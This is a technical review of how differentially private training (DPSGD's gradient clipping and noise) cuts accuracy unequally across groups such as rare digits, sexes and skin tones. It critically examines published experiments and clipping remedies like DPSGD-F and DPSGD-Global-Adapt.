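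Farrand and colleagues conclude that even a slight imbalance leads to unequal losses in accuracy. But they report that the gap changed little until the share of men fell to 0.1 per cent. It was about the same with 9,000 men as with 300, so imbalance is probably not its cause. Women outnumbered men in every run, so the gap may instead have arisen because smiles were harder to detect on men's faces under DPSGD.

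At the strictest budget, a total ε of 1.15, the gap was not the widest and, except at the most extreme imbalance, was the closest to the gap without privacy. The model was also much worse overall. With 10 per cent men, its accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 92 per cent without privacy. A model close to guessing makes similar numbers of errors in every group.

### The feedback between clipping and slow learning

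A model learns a rare group slowly even without privacy, because each step follows the average gradient of the whole batch. Clipping slows this learning further. Suppose each digit depends only on its own parameter, which starts 10 units from its best value, and the loss is half the squared distance between the two. The length of each example's gradient then equals that distance. The table uses the group shares and training settings from Xu and colleagues' digit experiment, with C = 1, but leaves out the noise.

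| Digit | Share of the data | Gradient norm at the start | At the end, without clipping | At the end, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9% | 10 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.9% | 10 | 3.1 | 8.8 |

Without clipping, each step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so a parameter that is far from its best value moves faster. With clipping, each step covers the same small distance as long as the gradient is longer than 1. The gradients for the 2s take about 8,300 steps to fall below that length, and those for the 8s would take about 98,000. DPSGD therefore clips the 8s' gradients at every step of the run, and they stay long because clipping slows the parameter's movement.

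Farrand and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between women and men stayed fairly constant during training without privacy. With DPSGD it grew as training went on, and it grew more when there were fewer men. They suggest a similar feedback, in which more and more of the men's photographs become outliers with gradients longer than C as the model improves on women. They did not report the gradient norms needed to test this.

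Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the gradient norms in their original digit experiment and tested clipping and noise separately. The table covers the 500 images of the digit 8.

| Training | Average gradient norm of the 8s | Accuracy on the 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs | 97% |
| Clipping only | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs | 93% |
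| Noise only | high at first, then a quick fall | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | up to 170, still 110 after 60 epochs | 77% |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, but together they lowered it by 20. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the 8s' gradients are long enough to outweigh the noise unless clipping shortens them. With noise alone, these gradients had norms above 20, so the gradients of the two or three 8s in a batch could add up to a vector of length 40 or more if they pointed the same way. After clipping, they could add up to a length of at most 2 or 3, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in that direction.

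The one-step estimate of Tran and colleagues adds the harm from clipping to the harm from noise. Here, the combined harm is more than twice the sum of the separate harms, so much of it must develop over many steps, as clipping and noise each change the gradients that the other acts on.

The gradients in the one-parameter calculation can only shrink, so it does not explain why the gradient norms of the 8s rose as high as 170. In a classifier with the usual loss, the error in the predicted probabilities is a vector no longer than √2, so a gradient norm of 100 requires a network whose scores change a great deal when its parameters change a little. Private training seems to have made the scores sensitive in this way for the common digits too. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the gradient norm of the 2s reached 13.5 even though the private model classified 92 per cent of them correctly.

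### Outcomes that are hard to predict

More examples or more training steps can shorten the gradients of a rare group, but they help less when the model cannot predict a group's outcomes from the available attributes. If two people have the same attributes but different incomes, no parameters fit both, so at least one of their gradients stays long.

Xu and colleagues looked for such an effect in two census datasets, using both the original and altered numbers of men and women in each.

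| Data | Men | Women | Men's accuracy drop | Women's accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Adult, equal numbers | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 points | 24.0 points |

In three of the four cases men lost more accuracy, although they were never the smaller group. Xu and colleagues suggest that the men's data were more complex relative to what the model could express, but they did not measure complexity. Input length is unlikely to be the reason, because each person's input contains a single 1 for every categorical attribute and numerical attributes between 0 and 1, so the inputs have similar lengths.

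The Adult figures have a simpler explanation. The private model had probably stopped identifying high earners almost entirely. Its task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, as about 31 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women in this dataset do. Predicting a low income for everyone would therefore be right for about 69 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women, and the private model was right for 68.7 per cent and 88.4 per cent. The reweighting method that Xu and colleagues tried as a simple remedy produced the same accuracy drops as DPSGD to three decimal places, which would be an odd coincidence unless both models made the same prediction for nearly everyone.

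Clipping alone can push a model in this direction. Suppose a model must give everyone the same probability of a high income, a quarter of people have one, and every input has length 2. The best probability is 0.25, but with C = 0.5, the value in these experiments, training settles at about 0.08. At that point, clipping cuts each high earner's gradient from 1.83 to 0.5 and leaves each low earner's at 0.17. Because there are three low earners for every high earner, the gradients cancel.

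On this reading, high earners lost the most on Adult. They make up about 25 per cent of the data, and men are more likely than women to be among them. This reading also explains why using equal numbers of men and women made so little difference. If the private model predicts a low income for everyone, its accuracy for men depends on the share of men with low incomes, not on how many men are in the training data.

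The Dutch data are a better test of the effect of group size. With equal numbers of men and women, men lost 10.6 percentage points more accuracy than women. When Xu and colleagues cut the number of women to 10,000, women lost 15.4 points more than men. The private model was then right for 46.6 per cent of women, which is worse than random guessing. Excess training loss followed the same pattern, at 0.25 for women and 0.03 for men after the cut.

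Group size can therefore reverse which sex loses more accuracy, but it cannot explain the gap that remains when there are equal numbers of men and women. This test also isolates group size less well than the one on digits, because removing women changes the mix of incomes. If high incomes are more common among men, removing two thirds of the women could make high income the more common outcome overall. Clipping would then favour predicting high incomes instead of low ones, and women would lose accuracy for that reason too.

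Xu and colleagues cite *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition* (Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2019) as further evidence that privacy does not always hurt the same groups most, but that paper concerns a different kind of privacy. Jaiswal and Mower Provost trained models to recognise emotion from speech and text while hiding the speaker's gender, rewarding the model when a second network failed to guess it. Their method uses neither clipping of individual gradients nor differential privacy, so an uneven effect on men and women there is not evidence about DPSGD.

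### Faces, text and speech

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had found the pattern in several other kinds of data in 2019, though not all their comparisons isolated a single difference between groups. For the gender classifier, they combined 29,500 lighter-skinned faces from one collection with 500 darker-skinned faces from another. Accuracy fell more on the darker faces, but the two groups differed in source as well as in size and skin colour. They also trained a model to predict age on 60,000 faces from a single collection, divided into 72 subgroups. Private training still tended to do worse on the smaller subgroups, and accuracy dropped most for the subgroups that had the lowest accuracy without it.

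They also classified tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. With DPSGD, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the standard tweets and fell much more on the African-American English tweets. However, so that the private model would learn in a reasonable time, they had given 90 per cent of the tweets an emoji that indicated both sentiment and dialect. The experiment therefore shows that the private model was slow to learn a rare symbol, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles a dialect.

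Class size did not fully predict how much worse the private model did. Among eight classes of plants and animals in nature photographs, the private model, with a total ε of 4.67, nearly matched the non-private one on the large classes and did much worse on the small ones. But both models did well on reptiles, which were relatively rare. A small class that is easy to recognise can apparently produce short gradients early enough in training to avoid most of the clipping.

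The researchers also trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The privacy guarantee covered each user, and clipping applied to a user's whole contribution. They argue that people who write varied texts send larger updates, which clipping shortens. Private training reduced accuracy for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. But for users with larger vocabularies, the private and non-private models were about equally accurate, which does not fit the argument well. The private model was much better for users with tiny vocabularies. It tended to predict very common words, and these users' posts consisted mostly of symbols that the researchers had replaced with a single common placeholder.

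Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, compared the best-served and worst-served groups on five datasets, four of which appear below. The score for text is F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The score for speech is mean squared error.

| Task | Smallest and largest group in training | Gap without privacy | Gap at a total ε of about 1 |
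|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 1,387 and 71,629 | 55.6 points of accuracy | 77.0 points |
| Topic of blog posts | 2,295 and 27,222 | 10.8 points of F1 | 13.6 points |
| Sentiment of UK reviews | 18,464 and 18,693 | 1.8 points of F1 | 3.7 points |
| Share-price volatility from executives' speech | 42 and 333 | 0.30 in squared error | 0.57 |

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. On the photographs, where blond men were the smallest group, average accuracy fell only from 95.4 to 93.2 per cent, while the gap between the best and worst groups grew by 21 points.

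The groups of reviewers were almost equal in size, but the wider gap on reviews is only weak evidence that privacy harms some groups for reasons unrelated to size. Hansen and colleagues tested on only about 200 reviews per group, and with so few, sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of 3.7 points between the best and worst of four groups. On blog posts, the gap was widest at the weakest privacy setting, 14.9 points at a total ε of about 9, and narrowed slightly as the privacy budget shrank.

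Hansen and colleagues also trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. With this objective, stricter privacy narrowed the gap on photographs from 51.4 points to 5.6, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3 to 87.3 per cent. They attribute the narrowing to the noise, which discourages overfitting. On speech, however, the gap widened from 0.22 to 0.42 in squared error, although it was smaller than with ordinary training.

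### How well gradient norms predict a group's loss

In every comparison for which Xu and colleagues report norms, the group with the larger average gradient norm at the end of private training lost more accuracy. This is weaker support for their explanation than it seems, because examples that the model gets wrong have both a high loss and a large gradient. The norm at the end of training therefore partly measures the drop in accuracy that it is meant to explain.

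A gradient norm measured before private training, or on a model trained without privacy, would be a better test. The non-private norms correctly identify the 8s, and also women in the version of the Dutch data with fewer women, where the norm is 0.30 for women and 0.12 for men. But they identify the wrong group in the original Adult data, where DPSGD reversed the order of the norms.

*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) used DPSGD at a total ε of 8 to predict length of stay from clinical notes, deaths in intensive care from structured records, and income from the Adult data. It reports the loss and the gradient norm before clipping for men and women, for younger and older people, and, in the clinical notes, for white and non-white patients. Among intensive-care patients, for example, the older half had a gradient norm of 1,338 and a loss of 53.7, while the younger half had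 a norm of 795 and a loss of 43.2.

Across all their models trained with ordinary DPSGD, the group with the larger norm had the higher average loss in 12 of 13 comparisons. In four of the 12, however, the group that did worse changed between the five training runs. We can tell because the average absolute gap in those cases is larger than the gap between the groups' average losses. The four are all three comparisons on clinical notes and the one between men and women in intensive care. The remaining eight cases consistently support the pattern and one contradicts it, but seven of the eight come from different models of the same Adult data.

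The exception is the comparison by age in the deeper of two networks trained on Adult. Younger people had a larger gradient norm than older people (3,014 against 1,906) but a smaller loss (134 against 180). These norms are also hard to compare with those of Xu and colleagues. They are still between about 0.4 and 2.4 after clipping at C = 0.1, so they must be norms of summed gradients, not averages. A sum can be large because the individual gradients are large, because there are many of them, or because they point the same way.

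A group with a high loss under DPSGD doesn't necessarily have a high cost of privacy, either, because its loss may also be high without privacy. In that deeper network, men's loss was 1.74 times women's without privacy and 1.80 times with it. For older and younger people, the ratio was 1.33 without privacy and 1.34 with it. Soleymani and colleagues take the association between gradient norms and losses as a sign that clipping harms the groups with large gradients, but here nearly all of the relative difference in loss was already present in the model trained without clipping.

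## How far tuning and pre-training change the gap

Most experiments so far used a single clipping bound and learning rate, often ones that suited ordinary training. Better settings might make the losses less unequal, which would mean part of the gap comes from the settings and not from DPSGD itself. A model can also start from parameters learned on public data, so it has less to learn from the private data.

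### Raising the clipping bound

Xu and colleagues repeated their digit experiment, which included only 500 images of an 8, at five values of the clipping bound C. They kept the noise multiplier at 0.8 and the total privacy budget at ε = 6.55, so the noise in each step grew in proportion to C.

| C | Accuracy drop for the 2s | Accuracy drop for the 8s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 68.1 points | 61.0 points |
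| 2 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

Clipping probably caused most of the accuracy loss at C = 1, as the one-step estimate for the 8s suggested, because both digits improved at C = 5 despite five times as much noise. Xu and colleagues conclude that raising a common C cannot remove the inequality, but the gap was still shrinking at C = 5, the highest value they tried.

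The 8s lost seven to ten times as much accuracy as the 2s at every C, so the higher bound helped both digits in roughly the same proportion. One possible reason is that raising C also lengthens the steps. If every gradient in a batch is longer than C, each clipped gradient is C times a vector u_i of length 1, and the step is

−ηC · (Σ u_i + σξ)/b,

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The learning rate η and the bound C appear only as a product. Raising C from 1 to 5 then has exactly the same effect as raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.05.

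In the earlier one-parameter calculation, the 8s' parameter started 10 units from its best value and ended 8.8 units away after training with C = 1. It ends 4.2 units away if C is raised to 5, and 4.1 units away if C stays at 1 and the learning rate is multiplied by five. Longer steps may also explain why the 8s lost only about 20 points in the original digit experiment, which used the same C and noise multiplier but a higher learning rate.

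Some of the real gradients were probably shorter than 5, and a higher C does reduce clipping for those. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues would have needed to lower the learning rate as they raised C. In the Google DeepMind study *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues build this correction into DPSGD by dividing every clipped gradient by C. In their experiments, performance did not depend strongly on C as long as C was not too large. If that also holds for the digits, a higher learning rate could have produced much of the improvement.

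### Choosing settings for the private model

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, object that earlier studies mostly added DPSGD to settings that worked without privacy, and so compared a good non-private model with a poor private one.

To test this, they trained three kinds of neural network on each of five datasets: a non-private one with its best settings, a private one with the same settings, and a private one with settings tuned on private models. The settings included the learning rate, clipping bound, batch size and number of layers. The groups were combinations of sex and race. The table shows the overall AUC, with the gap between the best and worst groups in brackets.

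| Task | Without privacy | DPSGD, same settings | DPSGD, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.906 (0.126) | 0.848 (0.223) | 0.901 (0.184) |
| Income (ACS, a newer census survey) | 0.888 (0.255) | 0.816 (0.350) | 0.882 (0.223) |
| Employment (ACS) | 0.884 (0.340) | 0.811 (0.313) | 0.870 (0.207) |
| Passing the bar exam (LSAC) | 0.834 (0.044) | 0.776 (0.042) | 0.796 (0.058) |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 0.690 (0.116) | 0.535 (0.130) | 0.686 (0.082) |

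With settings tuned for it, the private model nearly matched the non-private model's overall performance on every task except the bar exam. Its AUC gap was smaller than the non-private model's on three datasets, and its gap in the rate of positive predictions was smaller on all five. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that DPSGD does not necessarily make a model less fair.

On Adult and LSAC, however, the AUC gap was still wider than without privacy. The gaps can also depend on very few people. Adult, for example, had only 125 American Indian women for training and 60 for testing. The tuned private model's gap in error rates on Adult was exactly 0.8 in all ten runs, which suggests that a few test cases determined it.

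### Hundreds of settings on six datasets

Demelius and colleagues tested the claim again, with two groups in each dataset and a total ε of 5 for every private model. They tried all 384 combinations of settings on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, and 150 random ones on each of the other three datasets. For the private model that reused non-private settings, they still chose the best of three clipping bounds, so its results also show how far tuning C alone can help. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent and the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

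| Data and groups | Without privacy | DPSGD, same settings | DPSGD, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | 85.6 (11.3) | 84.9 (12.0) | 85.3 (11.8) |
| COMPAS: men, women | 65.3 (4.9) | 54.6 (11.5) | 64.8 (2.7) |
| ACS employment: with and without difficulty seeing | 83.3 (0.8) | 83.2 (0.5) | 83.3 (0.7) |
| Celebrity photographs: with and without glasses | 96.1 (5.4) | 93.8 (9.1) | 94.4 (9.3) |
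| Digits: 2, 8 | 97.8 (8.8) | 89.8 (33.4) | 91.9 (36.3) |

On LSAC, the gap was about 2 points both without privacy and with reused settings. The published gap for the tuned model is 9.2 points, but this is probably a misprint, because Demelius and colleagues count the result as an improvement.

Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets but did not reliably narrow the gap. DPSGD had widened the gaps on the digits and the photographs, and tuning did not significantly change either one.

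On COMPAS, tuning removed the extra gap, mainly because the untuned model had barely worked. In at least some runs it predicted that nobody would be re-arrested, which is correct for about 61 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men. That alone would produce a gap of about 11 points.

Across all the settings, more accurate private models tended to have smaller gaps, and private models with similar accuracy had similar gaps. Settings reused from non-private models were less predictable, with some working well and others greatly reducing accuracy and widening the gap. Demelius and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on private models, although this does not reliably fix the gap. They expect little further benefit from choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy.

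They also ran significance tests on the results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues and found that DPSGD with reused settings significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, Adult and ACS income. Tuning removed the effect on ACS income but not on Adult.

The difference between length error and direction error may explain why tuning helps only in some cases. A higher learning rate compensates for short steps, as does Adam, an optimiser included in both searches, which adjusts step lengths automatically. But neither change restores the weight that a rare group's long gradients lose when clipping changes the batch gradient's direction. Neither study measured the two errors, so this explanation is a conjecture.

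### Accuracy gaps and AUC gaps

The disagreement arises partly because Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used AUC, while most earlier studies used accuracy. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, but accuracy also depends on the threshold used to turn scores into predictions.

Suppose a model gives two high earners probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 of having a high income, and two low earners 0.3 and 0.2. If private training lowers these to 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, the AUC stays at 1 because both high earners still rank above both low earners. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies both high earners as low earners, so accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The same shift reduces accuracy less in a group with a smaller share of high earners. Clipping can cause such a shift, as we saw in the earlier calculation for high earners.

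A model can also be accurate for a group while ranking its members poorly. If 95 of 100 people in a group have low incomes, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 95 per cent accurate even if its scores rank them at random.

Demelius and colleagues found that DPSGD with reused settings widened the accuracy gap on Adult but not the AUC gap. On the employment data, it widened the AUC gap from 0.035 to 0.045 but not the accuracy gap. An unchanged AUC gap is therefore not evidence that privacy reduced accuracy equally for two groups.

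### The privacy cost of tuning

Every model trained during the search uses the private data, so the chosen settings can reveal something about it. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues include the search in their privacy budget. Each record appears in four of the five cross-validation runs, at ε = 5 per run, which adds up to 20. They add 2 for picking the best of many private runs, based on a theorem about such selection, and 5 for training the final model. The total of 27 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10¹¹, compared with about 150 for the final model alone.

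The private model with reused settings used the whole privacy budget of 27 for its single training run. Its overall AUC was still lower than the tuned model's on every dataset, so the tuned model's advantage did not come from less noise in the final run.

Demelius and colleagues report ε = 5 for each model without counting the hyperparameter search. Adding up the privacy budgets for all 384 settings, with each record used in four runs per setting, would give ε = 7,680. The actual privacy loss from publishing only the best model should be far smaller, and they cite practical attacks that recovered very little information from the choice of settings. Reusing settings tuned without privacy can also leak information, because that search used the data too and no ε covers it. They expect that a properly private search would find slightly worse settings but leave their conclusions about the gaps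 unchanged.

### Starting from public data

Berrada and colleagues trained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million public photographs without privacy, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on chest X-rays with DPSGD. On CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 X-rays, the private model reached an AUC of 89.2 per cent at a total ε of 8, compared with 90.0 per cent without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,000 X-rays, the AUC was 79.5 per cent with privacy and 81.1 per cent without.

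They then compared patients by age, sex, race, type of insurance and some combinations of these, averaging over 20 training runs. Each group's gap was the AUC for all patients minus the AUC for that group. Private and non-private models had similar gaps. The difference between their gaps averaged close to zero for both small and large groups, although it varied more among small ones.

On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gap between a group and the population still depended on the privacy budget, shrinking as the total ε rose from 0.5 to 8. The non-private models had larger maximum gaps than the private ones by age and insurance, but smaller ones by sex and race.

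This is good evidence that accurate private models need not be much worse at ranking patients in some groups than in others, but it does not cover diagnoses made at a fixed threshold. Earlier studies that Berrada and colleagues cite found that non-private models missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. A shift in predicted probabilities could make these missed diagnoses more common without changing any AUC.

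The experiment also does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because it includes no private X-ray model trained from scratch. The batches held 4,096 images, sixteen times as many as in the digit experiment. A group with 1 per cent of the data therefore had about 41 images in each batch instead of 2.6, which makes its gradient easier to detect amid the noise even without pre-training.

Pre-training also limits the privacy guarantee, which covers the patients whose X-rays were used for fine-tuning but not the people in the public photographs.

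### When better features shorten a group's gradients

A pre-trained network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. The simplest form of fine-tuning trains only a final layer on these features. With two classes, an example's gradient is then (p − y)x, as in the census classifier, except that x is now the list of features. If the features separate the classes well, a few steps bring p close to y, and the gradients become too short to be clipped.

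In the one-parameter calculation, if pre-training puts the 8s' parameter 2 units from its best value instead of 10, the parameter ends 0.84 units away with C = 1 and the same settings, compared with 0.62 without clipping. The excess loss from clipping is then about 0.16, down from about 34 with the original start. If pre-training helps only the common digits, the 8s' parameter still ends 8.8 units away and nearly all of their excess loss remains.

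*Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) supports the general point for overall accuracy. On two sets of small photographs, features from a larger model pre-trained on more data improved private accuracy more at a total ε of 1 than at 8.

Whether a group benefits depends on what the features capture. If the public data contain few examples resembling the group's, its errors and gradients can stay large. When people with identical attributes have different outcomes, no features derived from those attributes can help. Xu and Chen warn that the benefit shrinks as the pre-training data differ more from the private data. But Berrada and colleagues got good results on X-rays despite a large difference in subject matter, although they had to fine-tune every layer to get the best results.

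### Gaps between equally accurate models

Berrada and colleagues also trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. The private model reached 81 per cent accuracy at a total ε of 8, and the non-private model reached 93 per cent. The private model had wider gaps between classes. But when they stopped training a non-private model early, at about 80 per cent accuracy, its worst class did about as badly as the private model's. They conclude that the gap here comes from lower overall accuracy, and that better private training would narrow it.

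This comparison does not measure the accuracy lost to privacy. Private training still makes the model less accurate for people in the worst-served class, even if stopping ordinary training early would have harmed them just as much.

Results for single classes also varied widely between runs. Even across 50 private models at each privacy budget, it was unclear which class was worst, because a model that labelled too many animals as dogs labelled too few as cats. Averaging the parameters over recent training steps removed much of this variation. Apart from cats and birds, the worst class was deer when the total ε was below 4 and dogs when it was above 4.

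When Berrada and colleagues made one class rare, private and non-private models with the same overall accuracy could have different gaps between classes. With a quarter or half of the usual number of car images, the private model recognised cars as well as the non-private one, but with a tenth it did much worse. Results were even worse for cats, which are harder to recognise. With a tenth of the usual cat images, about 500, the private model was right about 75 per cent of the time overall but never labelled an image as a cat.

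## Clipping rules that share the cost differently

DPSGD clips everyone's gradients at the same length, even when its settings suit the data well. Several research teams have changed this rule. Some give each group its own clipping bound, and others change how a common rule treats long gradients.

### A separate bound for each group

Xu and colleagues designed DPSGD-F, which sets a new clipping bound for every group in each training step.

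1. Choose a base bound C₀. For each group k in the batch, count the gradients longer than C₀ and the gradients that are not.
2. Add Gaussian noise to these counts.
3. From the noisy counts, work out the clipped share of the group and the clipped share of the whole batch, and set C^k = C₀ · (1 + group's share / batch's share).
4. Clip each gradient at its own group's bound.
5. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise with standard deviation σ times the largest C^k, divide by b and update the model.

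The noise must be scaled to the largest clipping bound because one person in the group with that bound can change the sum by that much. Releasing the counts adds little privacy loss, since one person changes only one count, by 1. Xu and colleagues set the noise multiplier for the counts to ten times the one for the gradients. The counts then used about 0.01 of the total ε, which they offset by training the digit classifier for 19 fewer steps.

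In the earlier two-group batch, with C₀ = 1, one of group A's eight gradients and both of group B's are longer than C₀. The clipped share is 12.5 per cent for A, 100 per cent for B and 30 per cent for the batch. Without noise in the counts, A's bound is therefore 1.42 and B's is 4.33. These bounds shorten only B's longest gradient, from 5 to 4.33. B supplies 55 per cent of the gradient sum, compared with 57 per cent without clipping and 26 per cent with a common C of 1.

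The noise, however, is 4.33 times as large. At a one-step ε of 0.4, the expected gradient error rises from 0.31 to 1.35 for A and from 3.11 to 5.43 for B. DPSGD-F reduces clipping bias but adds noise for everyone, which makes this single step worse for both groups. It can still help over a long run, where clipping bias builds up faster than noise.

The rule depends on how many gradients are longer than C₀, but not on how much longer they are. If every gradient in a batch is longer than C₀, every group gets a bound of 2C₀, even if one group's gradients are fifty times as long as another's.

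### Group bounds against group weights

Xu and colleagues compared DPSGD-F with reweighting, which considers only group size. Reweighting clips every gradient at C₀ and then multiplies it by a weight, (b/K)/b^k, where K is the number of groups. The noise grows with the largest weight. The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points, with the 2s or the men first and the 8s or the women second.

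| Data | DPSGD | Reweighting | DPSGD-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all 8s | 8.5 and 7.2 | 8.9 and 6.9 | 3.4 and 3.6 |
| Digits, 500 8s | 7.1 and 68.1 | 15.1 and 15.1 | 2.8 and 4.3 |
| Adult, original | 7.4 and 2.8 | 7.4 and 2.8 | 2.9 and 1.6 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 8.6 and 24.0 | 14.2 and a gain of 2.5 | 2.8 and 4.4 |

On the digits with few 8s, reweighting equalised the accuracy losses but made the overall loss larger. An average batch gives each 8 a weight of about 11, so the noise is about 11 times as large, and overall accuracy fell by 15.0 points instead of 10.8. On Adult, reweighting made no difference. It favoured women, the smaller group, although men were losing more accuracy. On the Dutch data with fewer women, it gave each woman three times the weight of a man, which reversed the gap and left women with higher accuracy than in the non-private model.

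DPSGD-F reduced both groups' losses in every row. Some of this improvement probably comes from using higher bounds rather than separate ones. Ignoring the noise in the counts, C^k averages 2C₀ over the members of a batch, so DPSGD-F clips less on average than DPSGD with C = C₀. On Adult, any higher bound would weaken the push towards predicting a low income for everyone. Xu and colleagues did not test higher common bounds on the census data. They also suggest, as an example, treating losses as equal if they differ by no more than 5 points. Ordinary DPSGD already meets that standard on Adult, where the losses differ by 4.6 points.

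They did test higher common bounds on the digits. With C = 5, ordinary DPSGD lost 2.4 points of overall accuracy, slightly less than the 2.9 lost by DPSGD-F. But the 8s lost 9.5 points more than the 2s, compared with 1.5 more under DPSGD-F. Accuracy on the 8s was 6.7 points higher under DPSGD-F than under ordinary DPSGD with C = 5, while accuracy on the 2s was 1.4 points lower.

A common bound of 3 gives a closer comparison, because the largest group bound in DPSGD-F was also close to 3. Clipping and noise for the 8s are then about the same under both methods, but the 8s lost 20.1 points with the common bound and 4.3 with DPSGD-F. The tighter bounds on the other digits could explain the difference, since they give the 8s more relative weight.

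Another possible explanation is that DPSGD-F added too little noise. Esipova and colleagues print the algorithm as they found it in the published code, with noise proportional to C₀ instead of the largest bound. But they describe the method as scaling the noise to the largest bound, so the printed line may be a mistake. If the printed line is accurate, the noise was about a third of what the guarantee requires, and the true total ε was far above 6.55.

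DPSGD-F did less well when Esipova and colleagues ran it on a similar set of digits with a smaller network. The 8s lost 24.9 points and the 2s lost 8.5. This was still a large improvement for the 8s, which lost 57.9 points under DPSGD.

### Counting a very small group

In the digit experiment, the noise in each count had a standard deviation of 8, while an average batch contained 2.3 images of the digit 8. The estimated share of those images whose gradients were clipped was therefore mostly noise.

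Esipova and colleagues' published version sets negative counts to zero, which keeps the estimated share between 0 and 1. For a batch with two 8s, the estimated share averages about 0.57 if both have gradients longer than C₀ and about 0.43 if neither does, excluding batches in which both noisy counts are zero. The 8s probably received a high bound mainly because few of the common digits' gradients were longer than C₀, which made the batch's share small. A rare group with short gradients would also have received a high bound.

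Larger batches would make the counts more reliable. With batches of 4,096, as in the chest X-ray experiment, a group with 0.9 per cent of the data has about 37 members in each batch. Unreliable counts are a bigger problem for reweighting, because it divides by the noisy group size, which can be close to zero.

### A penalty for unequal harm

Tran and colleagues keep the clipping rule unchanged and add two penalties to the training loss. One penalty grows when clipping changes the batch gradient in a way that affects two groups differently. The other discourages predictions near the decision boundary, where noise raises the loss most.

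Esipova and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the penalties. On Adult, the penalties reduced the difference in excess loss between men and women from 0.17 to 0.05 but widened the difference in accuracy drop from 6.9 to 7.9 points. On the Dutch data, they reduced the difference in accuracy drop from 3.4 to 1.4 points but widened the difference in excess loss from 0.018 to 0.026.

The way the published code computes the second penalty, from each group's average prediction, may explain the result on Adult. If the model confidently predicts high incomes for half of a group and low incomes for the rest, the average is 0.5, so the penalty is the same as if every prediction were borderline. The model can avoid the penalty by giving everyone the same answer. Its accuracy on Adult, 68.8 per cent for men and 88.5 for women, is close to what it would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

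The method as Esipova and colleagues present it also has a privacy problem. Its penalties depend on the whole batch, so one record can change every other person's gradient, and clipping each gradient at C no longer limits that record's total effect to C. The code handles only two groups and was too slow for their image networks.

### One factor for every gradient

If most of the harm comes from changing the batch gradient's direction, the remedy is to shorten all gradients by the same factor. Esipova and colleagues found that an existing method, DPSGD-Global, already did this, although its designers wanted faster training and did not consider fairness. The method uses a second bound, Z, which is much higher than C₀. It multiplies each gradient no longer than Z by C₀/Z, so that none ends up longer than C₀, and discards the rest.

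DPSGD-Global discards gradients longer than Z, which can exclude the groups that most need help. Esipova and colleagues' variant, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shortens these gradients to length C₀ instead. It also adjusts Z after each training step, using a noisy count of the gradients longer than τZ, where τ is a tolerance close to 1. It raises Z if the count exceeds about a tenth of the batch and lowers it otherwise. Neither DPSGD-Global nor DPSGD-Global-Adapt uses group labels.

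The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points on the digits (total ε = 5.90) and on photographs of celebrities (total ε = 2.49). The models classified the photographs by gender, and the groups were people with and without glasses.

| Method | Digit 2 | Digit 8 | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSGD | 8.9 | 57.9 | 9.3 | 15.7 |
| DPSGD-F | 8.5 | 24.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| DPSGD-Global | 7.4 | 22.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
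| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 6.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt had the smallest accuracy loss for every group. The gap in excess loss between the two digits was about the same as with DPSGD-F (0.60 against 0.56), but the gap between the groups of photographs was much smaller (0.15 against 0.52). Esipova and colleagues also tracked each error during training and found that both global methods almost eliminated the direction error but increased the length and noise errors.

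### Global scaling as ordinary clipping

DPSGD-Global-Adapt is closer to ordinary DPSGD than it looks. Shortening a gradient to at most Z and then multiplying it by C₀/Z gives exactly the same result as its two-part rule. The noise, with standard deviation σC₀, is also C₀/Z times the noise that a clipping bound of Z would require. Each step is therefore identical to a DPSGD step with

clipping bound Z and learning rate η·C₀/Z.

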